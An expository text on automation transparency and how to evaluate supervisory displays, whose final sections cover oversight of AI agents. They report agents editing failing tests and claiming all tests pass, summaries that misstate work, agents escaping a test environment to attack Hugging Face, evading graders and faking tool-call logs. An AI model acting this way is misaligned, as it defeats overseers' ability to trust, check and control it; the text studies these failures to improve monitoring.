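Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, operators performed better when the display showed the activity of automation built into individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated displays, and transparency did not improve performance.

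These are the most realistic tests, and their results support a modest kind of transparency, close to the displays of inputs, modes and outputs already described. In the third experiment, the automation did a different job and its information was on separate displays, so either change could explain the different result. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle from components to agents.

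Two reviews of the field reached different conclusions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) covered 17 experiments and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. Transparency showed promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the information fitted into the main display.

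In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined tests of the SAT model and found the evidence for its predictions "not compelling". They object that designers put the same information at different levels in different experiments, that some effects on awareness were small, and that the tests needed a control condition without the model. The first objection is the most damaging, because if "level 2" means a bar chart in one study and a sentence about fog in another, averaging the studies gives a designer little help in deciding what to build.

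The two verdicts can be reconciled. Showing some relevant reasons often helps people judge advice, but no experiment has established that each further level helps more.

### Displaying uncertainty

If a planner shows only its best prediction, the dispatcher may treat 10:48 as a fact. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges instead of single probabilities, and graphics instead of numbers, though they admit that the research is "anything but clear" about which approach is best. People are especially bad at judging extreme probabilities. An increase in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

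In a study by Bass and colleagues of automated air traffic control, a graphic of the uncertainty in each aircraft's speed and heading worked better than the automation's overall probability estimate, even when the estimate came with the underlying logic. A plausible reason is that the graphic showed users where the uncertainty came from. For example, a dispatcher who reads "Fog could add 17 minutes" rather than "85% confident" knows to investigate the fog, perhaps with a weather camera.

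People also take different risks depending on whether the same odds are worded as a chance of success or of failure. Chen and colleagues therefore advise military designers to present outcomes as mission success, to counter people's excessive aversion to losses. But this uses the display to steer the decision. A dispatcher who reads "90% likely to arrive on time" may overlook the 10% chance of a late delivery, so showing both percentages would be fairer.

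Users may dislike a display of uncertainty even when it helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper on an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, reports that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. A designer who relies on users' preferences could therefore remove information that helps them.

All of this depends on the stated uncertainty being correct. Engineers can check it against records. Of the deliveries the planner gave a 90% chance of arriving on time, about 90% should have done so. If only 70% did, the display leads dispatchers to rely on the planner too much.

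### When an explanation makes mistakes harder to notice

The best-known contrary evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), which reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some could see which features of an apartment the model used and how much weight it gave each one. Others saw only the model's prediction, which was the same for both groups.

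People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, such as overvaluing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, because people occupied with the model's weights may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

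In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern in the second row of the table of 100 recommendations.

Defenders of transparency can reply that these explanations gave the wrong detail. The weights showed how the model priced apartments in general, but to catch the mistake, users needed to notice what was unusual about one apartment. This reply has some support, because the difference between the displays largely disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues drew people's attention to the unusual features. Defenders can also reply that the detail may be relevant but badly presented, as with the age of the fog report. An explanation can also be accurate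 and clear but irrelevant to the user's choice.

Each reply is reasonable in its own case, but if supporters of transparency credit it for every success and blame the particular design for every failure, no experiment can count as evidence against the principle. Their case would be stronger if they said before an experiment which detail should help, with which decisions, and why.

Even relevant information can be too much. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which a view into the automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They also note that some automation works well without any explanation. A car's electronic stability control, for example, corrects skids silently, and a driver has no time to read an explanation during a skid. But they add that Boeing assumed the same of the software in the 737 MAX, with disastrous results, so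 a designer needs good evidence that the user will never have to step in before leaving the explanation out.

### Explanations that a user can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. This fits most of the results above. Consider four explanations for sending the blood by the north road:

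| Explanation | Can the dispatcher check it? |
|---|---|
| "The planner considered traffic, weather and 14 other factors" | No; it would be equally true of a bad recommendation |
| "The north road scores 8.7 out of 10" | Only by learning how the planner calculates the score |
| "The bridge on the south road is closed" | Yes, with one telephone call |
| "The north road passes a petrol station" | Yes, but the answer would not change the choice of road |

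A useful reason makes a claim that the dispatcher can check against a source other than the planner. The recommendation would change if the claim were false, and checking it takes less work than planning the route from scratch. The first two explanations don't help the dispatcher check the recommendation, but they may still increase trust because they make the planner seem thorough.

Checking the stated reasons does not reveal a missing one. If the planner lacks the information that the blood must stay cold, every reason it displays may be true and the route still wrong. In Mercado's experiment, the agent made mistakes because its reasoning left out relevant information, and people caught more of these mistakes when they could see which factors it had included. This works best when the list of factors is short enough for people to notice what is missing. The explanation must also match how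 the system actually reached its recommendation, and a mismatch is a particular problem with the written reasoning of AI agents.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to high-stakes decisions. They discuss "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the recommendation. The planner could show the strongest fact against its own choice, such as that the bridge report is four hours old. This might help with strong automation bias, because the doubt would come from the planner the user is deferring to. But prompting on all 100 recommendations would interrupt the dispatcher 80 times when nothing was wrong, and people would soon dismiss the prompt by habit. A designer could reserve it for cases where a mistake would cause serious harm or the planner is relying on old data.

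A dispatcher who finds the outdated report also needs to be able to correct the planner (directability). When the dispatcher marks the bridge as open, the planner should recalculate this route and use the correction for the next van.

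## Measuring whether a display is observable

Woods and colleagues propose a demanding test for observability. The display should help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A display that shows people only what they expect or ask for fails this test, because it merely makes data available. Woods and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who valued a picture most when it "forces us to notice what we never expected to see". Radio astronomers discovered pulsars this way, after noticing an unusual pattern in their data.

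The test suits a supervisor's job, because nobody can search for a fault they do not suspect. According to Woods and Sarter, the mode labels in airliners do badly on it. But the test has no unit or pass mark, and a display that flashed at every change would do well on it by making people notice unexpected things, even though most of them would be useless. An evaluator therefore needs several measures, with little official guidance on which to choose. Mantua (2023) observes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve situation awareness, although there is no standard way to measure it.

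### Why asking the users is not enough

Users cannot report what they failed to notice, so their preferences do not show whether a display is observable. Preference matched performance in the naval experiment on dimming. But the unmanned-vehicle interface that showed uncertainty and the patient avatar used alone both improved some part of performance while scoring lower on usability. Preference is still worth recording, because staff may ignore a display they dislike.

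People are also poor judges of their own awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews that cover at least 477 studies. Most of the studies that compared the most common self-rating scale with answers to factual questions about the situation found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded at a task may rate their awareness too highly.

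Factual questions can also fail to test observability. If an evaluator tells operators to watch a tank's level and later asks what it was, the evaluator has already located the relevant data for them. Their answers show whether they can read and remember the level, but not whether they would have looked at it unprompted.

### Detection and diagnosis

The most direct measure is the share of people who notice an event that nobody told them to expect. Researchers introduce a change without warning during a realistic task and record whether the participant mentions it or acts on it. The change has to surprise participants, because people are more likely to notice an event they expect. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) pooled 35 studies of rare events in flight simulators and found that pilots' expectations had a large effect on how often they missed one.

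Some of the events should also happen away from the new display, because it may draw attention from everything else, as the highway in the sky did. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) found a similar problem with graphical displays of the route in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. An evaluation limited to the task a display was built for would miss this problem.

Evaluators must count false reports as well. Suppose people using display A detect 70% of faults and report a fault in 10% of fault-free runs, while people using display B detect 80% but report a fault in 40% of fault-free runs. Signal detection theory combines the two rates:

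d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-report rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The result is about 1.8 for A and 1.1 for B, so people distinguish faults from normal operation better with A, even though they detect more faults with B.

Time to detection shows how long a supervisor would have left to act, but it can't be recorded for people who never notice the fault. Suppose ten people use each display. With the old one, five notice a fault after 40 seconds and five miss it. With the new one, five notice after 40 seconds, three more after 100, and two miss it. The average time among those who noticed rises from 40 to 62.5 seconds, so the new display looks slower even though more people noticed the fault. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting what share of all participants had noticed after one minute, two minutes and so on.

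Evaluators should treat time to correct diagnosis the same way. A lucky guess can also produce a short time, so they should record every cause a participant names. Someone who blames a sensor, then a pump and finally a leak might have shut down the pump unnecessarily before identifying the leak.

### Does SAGAT measure awareness or memory?

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known test of awareness. Researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask participants about the situation, then check their answers against what was happening. For the warm-water tank, they might ask for the temperature of the incoming water (perception), whether the heater is working harder than usual (comprehension) and what the level will be in five minutes (projection).

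Critics of SAGAT object that participants have to answer from memory. An operator who can find a reading at a glance doesn't need to memorise it, so a good display could even lower the score. In a 2009 study, Walker and colleagues found a similar effect when separated teams planned a task together by voice alone or with richer media such as video. SAGAT scores fell as the media became richer, apparently because people could rely on the equipment for more of the information.

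Another experiment raises similar doubts. Eighty-six students watched 90-second videos of six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. After each video the screen went blank, and they drew where the pointers had been. They put 58% of the pointers on the correct side of the threshold, when guessing would have given 50%. Their scores correlated at only 0.20 with the number of crossings they had caught. But the pointers moved at random, so the students had nothing to understand, and an operator would probably remember a meaningful process better.

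Endsley's reviews support SAGAT. She found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, and no harm to performance or workload in the 11 studies that checked for it. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected 85.5% of the differences in awareness that researchers had expected on theoretical grounds, and 94% in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. *Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that SAGAT may be the best current practice.

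The working memory result is good evidence against the claim that SAGAT merely rewards people with good memories. It does not resolve the objection about displays that people can safely rely on instead of remembering. The detection rates don't resolve this objection either, because a display that was merely easier to remember could also produce the expected difference.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on while participants answer questions, and times their answers. In principle this comes closer to measuring observability, because response time roughly measures the work needed to extract an answer from the display. But participants still learn from the question what to look for, and a busy person answers more slowly with any display. SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences, and in 6 of 15 studies the questions worsened performance or workload.

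Neither method suits real operations well, since nobody can freeze an aircraft in flight and extra questions may distract its crew. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, 2025) tested recordings of brain activity as a way to monitor awareness without interrupting the task.

### Eye movements, workload and decisions

Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the task either. In the experiment with the dials, the share of crossings at which a student was looking at the correct dial correlated at 0.78 with the share the student caught. This comparison favoured eye tracking, because it is hard to catch a crossing without looking at the dial at that moment.

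Looking at a display does not prove that a person understands it. Nine of the Boeing 747 pilots looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing. People can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking at it, and a long look may mean either interest or confusion. *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, which pooled 26 eye-tracking studies, found that the relationship between gaze and performance depended strongly on how well a simulation preserved the information demands of the real task.

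Workload ratings come closer to the definition of observability, which concerns mental work. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Many researchers average the six ratings, each out of 100. If a more attractive display cut frustration by 60 points and changed no other rating, the average would fall by 10 even though mental demand stayed the same. Workload can also be low because a person missed a fault and never had to deal with it. Evaluators should therefore compare workload separately among people who found the fault and people who missed it.

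Decision quality matters most to the company, but it depends on much more than the display. An operator may understand a leak and choose the wrong valve, or choose the right one by luck. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and performance, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. Either way, an evaluator who has shown that a display improves awareness still has to test whether it improves decisions.

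### An evaluation of two displays

Suppose a company wants to compare two displays for the warm-water tank, which has an automatic level controller. The old display lists readings as numbers. The new one draws the water and heat balances and shows how far the controller has opened the inlet valve. Both have the same sensors, update rate and alarms. A third display, tested with its own group, could print the calculated balances as numbers, which would separate the benefit of drawing them from the benefit of calculating them.

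The company assigns operators to the displays at random and trains the groups until they handle routine work and familiar faults equally well. Otherwise, years of practice with the old display would bias the comparison against the new one. Every run starts with the tank in the same state. Some runs have no faults, and others include a hidden leak, a failing heater or a stuck level gauge.

One further fault has to be unforeseen, so an engineer who has not seen the new display chooses it. A one-way valve fails, and used water from the factory flows back into the tank's supply. Half of the 6 litres entering each minute is now cold water at 15 °C and half is returned water at 35 °C, so the mixture enters at 25 °C and the heater's power falls from 8.4 to 4.2 kilowatts. The level, flows and tank temperature all stay on target. Both balances still hold, so the new display has no built-in advantage.

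This fault comes in the first scored run, while it can still surprise people. For five minutes the evaluator says nothing. Afterwards the evaluator gives everyone two prompts, each of which removes one kind of work, so that a person who failed to locate the readings can still get a score for integrating them. The percentages below are invented:

| Score | What the evaluator provides | What the participant must do | Old display | New display |
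|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Nothing | Point out the unusual inlet temperature or heater power | 50% | 70% |
| Integrating | The names of the two readings | Explain that warmer incoming water needs less heating | 60% | 85% |
| Interpreting | That explanation | Suspect returning water and stop the supply | 55% | 57% |

These results would mean that the new display helped people find and connect the readings, but hardly helped them work out what was wrong. The company might then do better to improve its training than to add another graphic. Scorers should work from transcripts that do not reveal which display each participant used.

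### How many people the evaluation needs

The company's main question is whether the rise from 50% to 70% in unprompted detection is real. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% power), using a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

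A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives 93 people per group. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 60% would take about 384 per group.

Studies of experts rarely come near these sample sizes. A simulator study may involve only eight to ten pilots, and the study of ecological displays at Halden used six crews. Licensed operators are scarce, and their employers need them at work. If each participant needed half a day in a full simulator, 180 people would occupy it for 90 days. When operators work in pairs, each pair yields one result, so the evaluation would need 360 operators.

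With 12 experts in each group, the chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 70% is only about one in six. If 6 of them noticed the fault with the old display and 8 with the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 22 percentage points worse to 56 points better for the new display. Such a study could miss a large benefit, so a nonsignificant result would not show that the displays are equally good.

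A repeated-measures design, in which everyone uses both displays, can help because it collects more data from each person and largely cancels out differences in ability. If 25% of people would notice the fault only with the new display and 5% only with the old one, about 57 people in total would be enough, instead of 180.

Testing each participant with both displays requires fewer participants, but it also requires two unforeseen faults of equal difficulty. Only the first fault is a real surprise, even if half the participants start with each display to balance this effect between the displays. If people become so alert that 95% notice the second fault with either display, that half of the data will be almost useless for comparing the displays.

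The company could instead keep separate groups and give each person several faults. One person's results tend to resemble each other, so giving six faults to one person provides less information than giving one fault to each of six people. If ρ is the correlation between one person's results and m is the number of faults per person, each group needs about 90 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m people. With a correlation of 0.3, six faults per person reduce the group from 90 to 38. At that correlation, no number of faults could reduce it below 27, because extra runs add data about the same people but no new people.

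Researchers can also combine small studies, as Wickens and colleagues did with studies of pilots' responses to unexpected events. This works best when the studies define a missed event in the same way, so researchers should publish the events, time limits and individual results of even small evaluations.

Testing many participants does not make up for testing few faults. If all 180 people face the same failed valve, the company learns a lot about that valve but little about the next unforeseen fault. It could instead divide them among ten unforeseen faults, with 18 people on each. Each person would still be surprised, but the result would no longer depend on one engineer's choice of fault.

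## Supervising AI agents from logs, reasoning traces and summaries

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a file editor or web browser, reads the result and chooses the next action. Its supervisor typically describes a task in ordinary language, lets the agent work and later checks what it did. Software records nearly all of the agent's work as text, so data availability is high, but few people could read it all.

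The Surfing Complexity blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* describes a study in which the AI company Anthropic estimated how long its staff would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. At an assumed 250 words a minute, the reading would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The engineering and research figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week and amounts to more than six million words.

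### The records an agent leaves

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix invoices that show the wrong date. The agent makes 65 tool calls, which are requests to read a file, run a command or use some other tool. A test fails at call 38, the agent edits that test at call 41, and the test passes at call 42. The developer can look at six kinds of record, some of which come from the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls.

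| Record | Who or what writes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer | "Fix the invoice dates" |
| Tool calls and results | The harness | 65 entries, including the failed test |
| Changed files | The version-control system | Three program files and one test file |
| Written reasoning | The model | "This test looks outdated" |
| Messages to other agents | The model | A request to check the date format |
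| Summary | The model | "Fixed the dates. All tests pass." |

The developer could miss the problem even if all of these records were accurate. To see that the agent changed a failing test, the developer has to locate call 41 among 65 entries and integrate it with calls 38 and 42. To interpret the change, the developer has to decide whether the test really was outdated or the agent had hidden a bug. That depends on what date an invoice should show, which may not be in the log.

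A plant display can check flows and levels against a mass balance, but no physical law defines a correct change to a program. A designer can still compare records from different sources. If the summary reads "All tests pass", the log should contain a successful test run after the last edit, and the test files should normally be unchanged. In the example, the log contains such a run, but the test files had changed. A display could show these two facts side by side. Developers do change tests for good reasons, so the supervisor would still need to check why these changed.

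An agent's actions are also harder to predict than an autopilot's. Software can predict an aircraft's path from the autopilot's active mode and settings, but a language model has no comparable short list of modes, and it may later depart from the plan it writes.

### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many developers read the agent's summary first and look at little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls, about 65 for each session that had any. A summary referred to about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a language model only the summary and asked it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken. It recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

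A good summary leaves out most actions, because a supervisor doesn't need a list of every file the agent opened. The strict counting method also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I corrected all twelve templates" would account for only one edit. The figures are therefore better evidence that summaries are short than that they mislead. But the share of actions mentioned was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a supervisor can't use a sparse summary as a warning sign.

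The second part of the study asked whether summaries describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. The researchers sorted every planned, executed and reported step into six types, such as reading, writing and executing a command. Let P be the sequence of planned types, L the log and R the summary. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two lists share in the same order, and the bars give the number of steps in a list. Then:

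divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a correction and execute the tests. It reads twice and writes twice, then stops without running the tests. Its summary, "I corrected the dates and ran the tests", lists a write step and an execute step. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so the divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the summary matches the plan better than it matches the log.

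Summaries were more biased towards the plan the further execution departed from it, which is when a supervisor most needs an accurate account. They were not biased towards the plan overall. The researchers could measure this in only 2,327 sessions, because the others lacked a recognisable plan or another required record.

In their data, some agents kept a formal task list and also stated plans in ordinary sentences. In the 535 sessions with both, the two agreed poorly, averaging 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agents tended to write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the sentences later, after reading the code. A display that showed only the task list could therefore leave the supervisor looking at steps the agent had since replaced.

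### Interfaces for checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that used a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology firm ran several tasks at once on Magentic-UI, an existing interface that showed the agent's plan, a list of its actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

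Of 31 attempts at the set tasks that finished without technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. Ten of the 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets were wrong. In another task, the log showed that the agent had put three items in a food order, but the browser showed only two in the cart. The participant had both pieces of evidence but did not connect them, and believed the log. Participants also found the text verbose and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else.

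The second study asked people whether the agent's answer to a finished task was right. It compared a flowchart of the agent's process, a summary built on citations, and a specification of the task. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification, which they also liked best. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

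The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For example, a parent comparing aquarium tickets might be able to check an assumption about which children enter free much faster than a list of web pages the agent visited. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than before. Their accuracy hardly changed (a gain of 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

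The study had only 12 participants, so the small gain in accuracy could reflect a real benefit or chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying because it suggests that a tidier display can lead people to believe a wrong answer has been checked. An evaluation based only on speed and satisfaction would have counted this interface as a clear success.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention three other studies that suggest checking is limited in practice. In one, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. In another, seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The third compared ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, and found that the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than their ability to correct them.

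### Approval requests

An approval request pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. The supervisor doesn't have to locate the action, but still has to work out what it would do.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what agents' permission requests display. Some display only a prompt to allow the action, so the user has to guess what it involves. Others show the raw command, which technical users can often judge but most other people can't. The most informative formats show the exact lines that will change in a file, or an outline of the plan, but products rarely use them for single commands, which account for most requests.

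Even an expert may be unable to judge a command by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. A more useful request would list the files that the script would create, change or delete.

The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. They knew the risk, but would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request did not show the command's effect on the files. These numbers don't measure how often people approve requests without reading them, because people seldom report a careless approval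 that does no harm. An evaluator could measure that directly by planting a few harmless requests that any attentive user would refuse.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A rising approval rate may therefore reflect fatigue rather than growing trust.

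One remedy is to ask the developer only about irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% of tool calls matched patterns for such commands. Asking about every call would interrupt the developer about 65 times a session, while asking only about these would do so about once in five sessions. But a fixed list of dangerous commands ignores context, as a fixed ranking of alarms does. It would trigger a request when an agent clears out a temporary folder, but not for the agent that edited the failing test.

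Agents also ask for trivial and serious things in the same tone. An engineer quoted by Surfing Complexity compared them to children who ask with equal urgency for help opening a juice box and help with a bleeding finger.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives rules for how a harness should ask a user for approval. The harness should display its own reason for asking before the agent's description, because the model may write a calm explanation for a dangerous command. The harness should never answer a request automatically while it is running. Stopping the agent should withdraw any open requests, so that a late tap on a phone cannot approve an action the user has forgotten. The paper also describes a safer but slower design in which the user can refuse requests on a locked phone but cannot approve them.

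Refusing a request may not be enough to keep an agent within the limits a supervisor intends. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary they had tried to set. The supervisor needs a way to direct the agent (directability) as well as a clearer display. For example, the supervisor could attach a reason to a refusal, such as "do not change anything outside the invoice folder". The harness could apply it to later steps, and the display could mark any attempt to violate it.

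### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

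The company's staff had seen parts of this activity before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following sequence.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to test agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
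| 4–5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then credentials belonging to Hugging Face users | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack on 16 July |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The important alerts are easier to pick out in hindsight, but the first had already directed responders to the relevant data, and on 27 June they connected it with the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware in early July of the board or of the significance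 of the agents' communication. The company had the relevant facts but had not brought them together for the people who had to interpret them.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. The part of the service that had held the message board contained about 20 million entries. The agents had started their messages with the same two letters, and OpenAI gave the investigators the 1.2 million entries that began that way. Most were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The investigators also worked with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that the other 18.8 million entries did not look like messages.

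The investigators next needed transcripts, the full records of what individual agents did and wrote. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later a larger set chosen by searching for use of the board. The final collection held about 1,300. To find out what was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

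The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They could then plot messages per hour by subject. The plot shows a shift from questions and requests for help towards shared information, which nobody could have seen by reading messages one at a time. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

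The agents' writing was hard to read because they used compressed strings of capitals and code names that made little sense out of context. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant the first phase of some collective project until their third visit, when they learned that it was the name of an agent.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). If the average was 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

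Those agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to read and often failed to emphasise the main findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One, for example, described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that such an investigation would not have been feasible in six days without the agents.

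### What written reasoning can reveal

The investigators learned much of what they know about motives from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. Cockpit instruments give a supervisor nothing comparable. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then carried on. OpenAI reports that the models' reasoning was also highly explicit about attempts to deceive the automated graders.

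But a model's written reasoning is text it generates, not a record of its computation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which a model's stated reasoning differed from the process that led to its answer. A stated plan to deceive is therefore stronger evidence than an innocent explanation. A supervisor has good grounds to step in if an agent writes that it is going to alter a test to hide a failure, but learns much less from "This test looks outdated", because an agent hiding a failure might write the same thing. METR found very little reasoning about evading human reviewers, but cautioned that its scans could not rule out stronger examples.

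Users may not see the full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in the study of summaries contained separate reasoning entries. These entries had a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that the developers got shortened versions of the reasoning.

Tool logs are more trustworthy than an agent's reasoning traces or summaries because the harness writes them, but only if the agent cannot alter them. METR estimates that agents had faked the recorded details of tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts it examined. It describes the successful cases it found as small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. A supervisor's display should use a copy of the log that the agent cannot edit or overwrite.

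Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, could eventually give supervisors another source of information. For example, researchers can train a small program called a probe to recognise internal patterns that accompany false statements. A display could show the probe's reading beside the agent's written explanation, so that the supervisor could look closer when the two disagree.

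A supervisor would also find it hard to check a probe reading of "0.8" without knowing what triggered it. A probe trained on known kinds of deception might miss a new kind, and many of its alarms would be false if deception were rare. High accuracy on labelled examples would therefore be weak evidence that the probe is useful on a display. The relevant test would compare supervisors who see the probe's reading with supervisors who have only the logs, and measure whether the first group catches more hidden problems without rejecting more good work.

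### Using AI to monitor AI

The strongest reason to let models monitor agents is that people cannot read everything themselves, but models have also made useful findings. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of the reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

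OpenAI writes that the monitoring system it has deployed since the Hugging Face incident would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also tried auto-review, a tool that uses a second model to check tool calls that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

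These are the company's own results on an incident it already understood, and the report does not include the number of false alarms the same settings would produce on ordinary work. Staff might also have responded to an earlier alert as they did to the one on 27 June. To address that problem, OpenAI has introduced a procedure under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A responder then no longer has to understand what the agents are doing before stopping them. The pauses will interrupt experiments, and too many interruptions would put pressure on staff to dismiss alerts quickly.

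Woods (2025) draws on aviation in his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He argues that agents will misbehave as people give them more authority, and that the consequences will be larger when the agents are more capable. He repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines, which act appropriately for their model of the world when the actual world is different.

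The July incident was partly similar. Many of the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they went to great lengths to get around the grader. METR understands that OpenAI was not using such a grader.

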